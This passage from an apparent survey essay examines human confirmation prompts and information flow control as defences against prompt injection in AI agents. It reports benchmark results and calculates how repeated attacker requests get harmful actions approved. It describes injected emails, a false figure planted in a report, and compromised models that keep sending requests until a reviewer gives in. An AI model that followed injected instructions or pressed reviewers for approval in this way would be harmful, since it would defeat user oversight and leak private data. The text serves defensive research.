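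With information flow control, people decide only about actions that fail a check. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Kolluri and colleagues report that their agent Prudentia, using o3-mini, completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24% for an agent that requests approval of every consequential action. Overall, Prudentia needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than that agent.

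On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, Prudentia requested no confirmations and no attack succeeded. The tasks were upvoting and commenting on posts, which the agent could do without reading text written by strangers. Confirmation becomes necessary when a task depends on such text, such as when a tenant asks the agent to do what a landlord's email requests. For these cases, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would review and stop any harmful call, and they leave the design of the confirmation prompt to future work. The label checks therefore give a firm guarantee only for actions that pass them, and the safety of any other action depends on the person's answer.

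Software can settle some of these remaining cases too. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that can endorse an untrusted value by comparing it with an expected value instead of asking a person. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a value of their own choosing accepted. For example, if the tenant's contacts already contain the landlord's address, the runtime can accept a matching address from an email. It can't check a new address this way because there is no expected value to compare it with. The comparison also doesn't help with a task like "follow the instructions on screen", where the untrusted text defines the whole job.

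*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared rules, model-based defences and human approval on 13 tasks. The strictest rules limited the agent to what each task needed and restricted where confidential data could go. Under these rules, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, but only 7.7% of attacks succeeded. All the successes came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker got it to include a false figure. Rules about recipients or file names would not catch that, but a person who knew the true figure might.

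Aljumaily and colleagues used a simulated human reviewer, so the results follow from their assumptions. Without the rules, a fully compromised model that kept sending requests eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Even a simulated reviewer that never tired and caught 90% of harmful requests failed in 92.6% of runs, about the rate expected from 25 independent attempts.

Limiting the number of confirmation requests per task, and automatically refusing any beyond the limit, helped only when the limit was very low. The attacker got a severe action through in 17% of runs with a limit of one request, 37% with two and 98% with eight. Under the strictest rules, no severe actions got through, with or without a reviewer. The reviewer still reduced the remaining, milder harm by about 60%, but only when untrusted data triggered the requests. Asking about severe actions added nothing because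 the rules had already blocked them.

### Five attempts, and one attack in a thousand

Hossain and colleagues' experiment allows a similar calculation for real people. With the ledger, their best interface, participants approved 24.2% of harmful requests. If an attacker makes five attempts and each has that chance of success, the probability of at least one approval is

1 − (1 − 0.242)⁵ ≈ 0.75

People approve 55% of harmful requests when shown the short description that many products use, so an attacker who tries five times has a 98% chance of getting at least one approved. To keep that chance below 5%, people would have to approve no more than about one harmful request in a hundred.

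The 75% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This fits an attacker who sends the same email to five people better than one who targets the same person five times. If about a quarter of people approved everything and the rest refused every harmful request, repeated attempts on one person would succeed only about 24% of the time. A refusal might also make someone suspicious of the next request, or a series of requests might wear them down. A sensible attacker would also favor the attacks that people approve most often. Participants approved 27.5% of cumulative violations, and at that rate at least one of five attempts would succeed about 80% of the time.

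Legitimate requests are the other side of the problem. Participants refused 17 of 120 with the ledger, or 14.2%. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious and that people refuse at the same rates as in the experiment:

- Legitimate requests refused: 999 × 0.142 ≈ 142
- Malicious requests refused: 1 × 0.758 ≈ 0.76

More than 99% of refusals would therefore be mistakes, and the attack would still have about a one-in-four chance of getting through.

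The main assumption here is that people would respond to rare attacks as they did in the experiment, where half of the requests were harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend testing different rates. The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. The true rate is unknown for most users and could be much lower.

Sending people fewer legitimate requests would reduce mistaken refusals. If a system cut these requests by a factor of 2.9, the most Prudentia achieved, the 142 refusals would fall to about 49. Limiting the attacker's attempts would lower the 75%, but a limit for each task doesn't stop the attacker from sending another email later.

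### What would let a confirmation bear weight

A designer could rely on a person's approval for a consequential decision if five conditions held:

1. The display is truthful.
2. The approval is valid only for the exact action shown.
3. Prompts are rare.
4. The prompt contains facts that the user can judge.
5. A wrong approval does limited damage.

Researchers have made progress on each of them separately.

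| Condition | Closest demonstration | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful display | Kodathala and colleagues' gateway writes the request from the stored call | A test with real users, and protection if someone takes over the approval page |
| Binding | The same gateway, with a computer-checked proof | Assurance that the agent can't act by another route |
| Rare prompts | Prudentia needs up to 2.9 times fewer approvals | Evidence that people judge the remaining prompts well |
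| Facts the user can judge | The ledger cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 24% | A much lower rate, measured when attacks are rare |
| Limited damage | Strict rules prevented all severe actions in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation | A test of the whole design with real people |

The first two conditions correspond to Consent Integrity, Weng's requirement that users see the real action and that only that action can run. Users can still misjudge an action when these conditions hold, but the action they judge is the one that would run.

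Standing rules with clear limits can also reduce the number of confirmation prompts. In the ConLeash study reported in *Options, Not Clicks*, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a new prompt because they fell within limits the participant had already set. Several calls often carry out one decision, so asking about each is wasteful. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) still lists reducing repeated approvals without loosening the limits on what the agent may do as an open challenge.

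The third and fifth conditions can conflict, because endorsing a whole email saves questions but makes a mistake about that email more costly.

OpenAI explains the idea of limiting damage by comparing an agent to a customer service worker. A company expects customers to sometimes deceive its staff, so its software limits how much any worker can refund. The company still wants workers to judge claims well, but one bad decision can't ruin it. Financial losses are easy to limit this way, and backups make it easy to limit the harm from many deletions. Leaks of private information are harder to limit, because a single email can disclose everything that matters.

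No system has been shown to meet all five conditions together. The ledger comes closest, because its monitor can both inform people and block violations by itself, but Hossain and colleagues tested these two functions separately.

The two sets of results give a rough idea of what the combination might achieve. Suppose the monitor blocked whatever it judged a violation and asked a person only when it returned "unknown". Depending on the person's answers, between 6% and 11% of harmful actions would run instead of 24%, and at most 6% of harmless ones would fail instead of 14%. The person would answer eight questions instead of 240.

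That estimate is for scripted situations in which the user had stated a restriction. The monitor would also miss the same attack each time, so an attacker who found a gap could keep using it. The agent would still need a fixed rule against sending certain data where a mistake would be serious.

For the tenant, the rule could be that nothing from identity documents or bank statements leaves in an email unless the tenant has selected it in a system window. Strict enforcement would cause some false alarms because labels spread so widely. With this rule in place, the agent could ask, "This email gives a new address for your landlord. Should I send your moving date there?" The tenant can check with the landlord before answering. If they approve without checking and the address is false, a stranger learns when they are moving in, which could be useful to a burglar. But their answer doesn't affect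 whether the passport and bank statements are sent.
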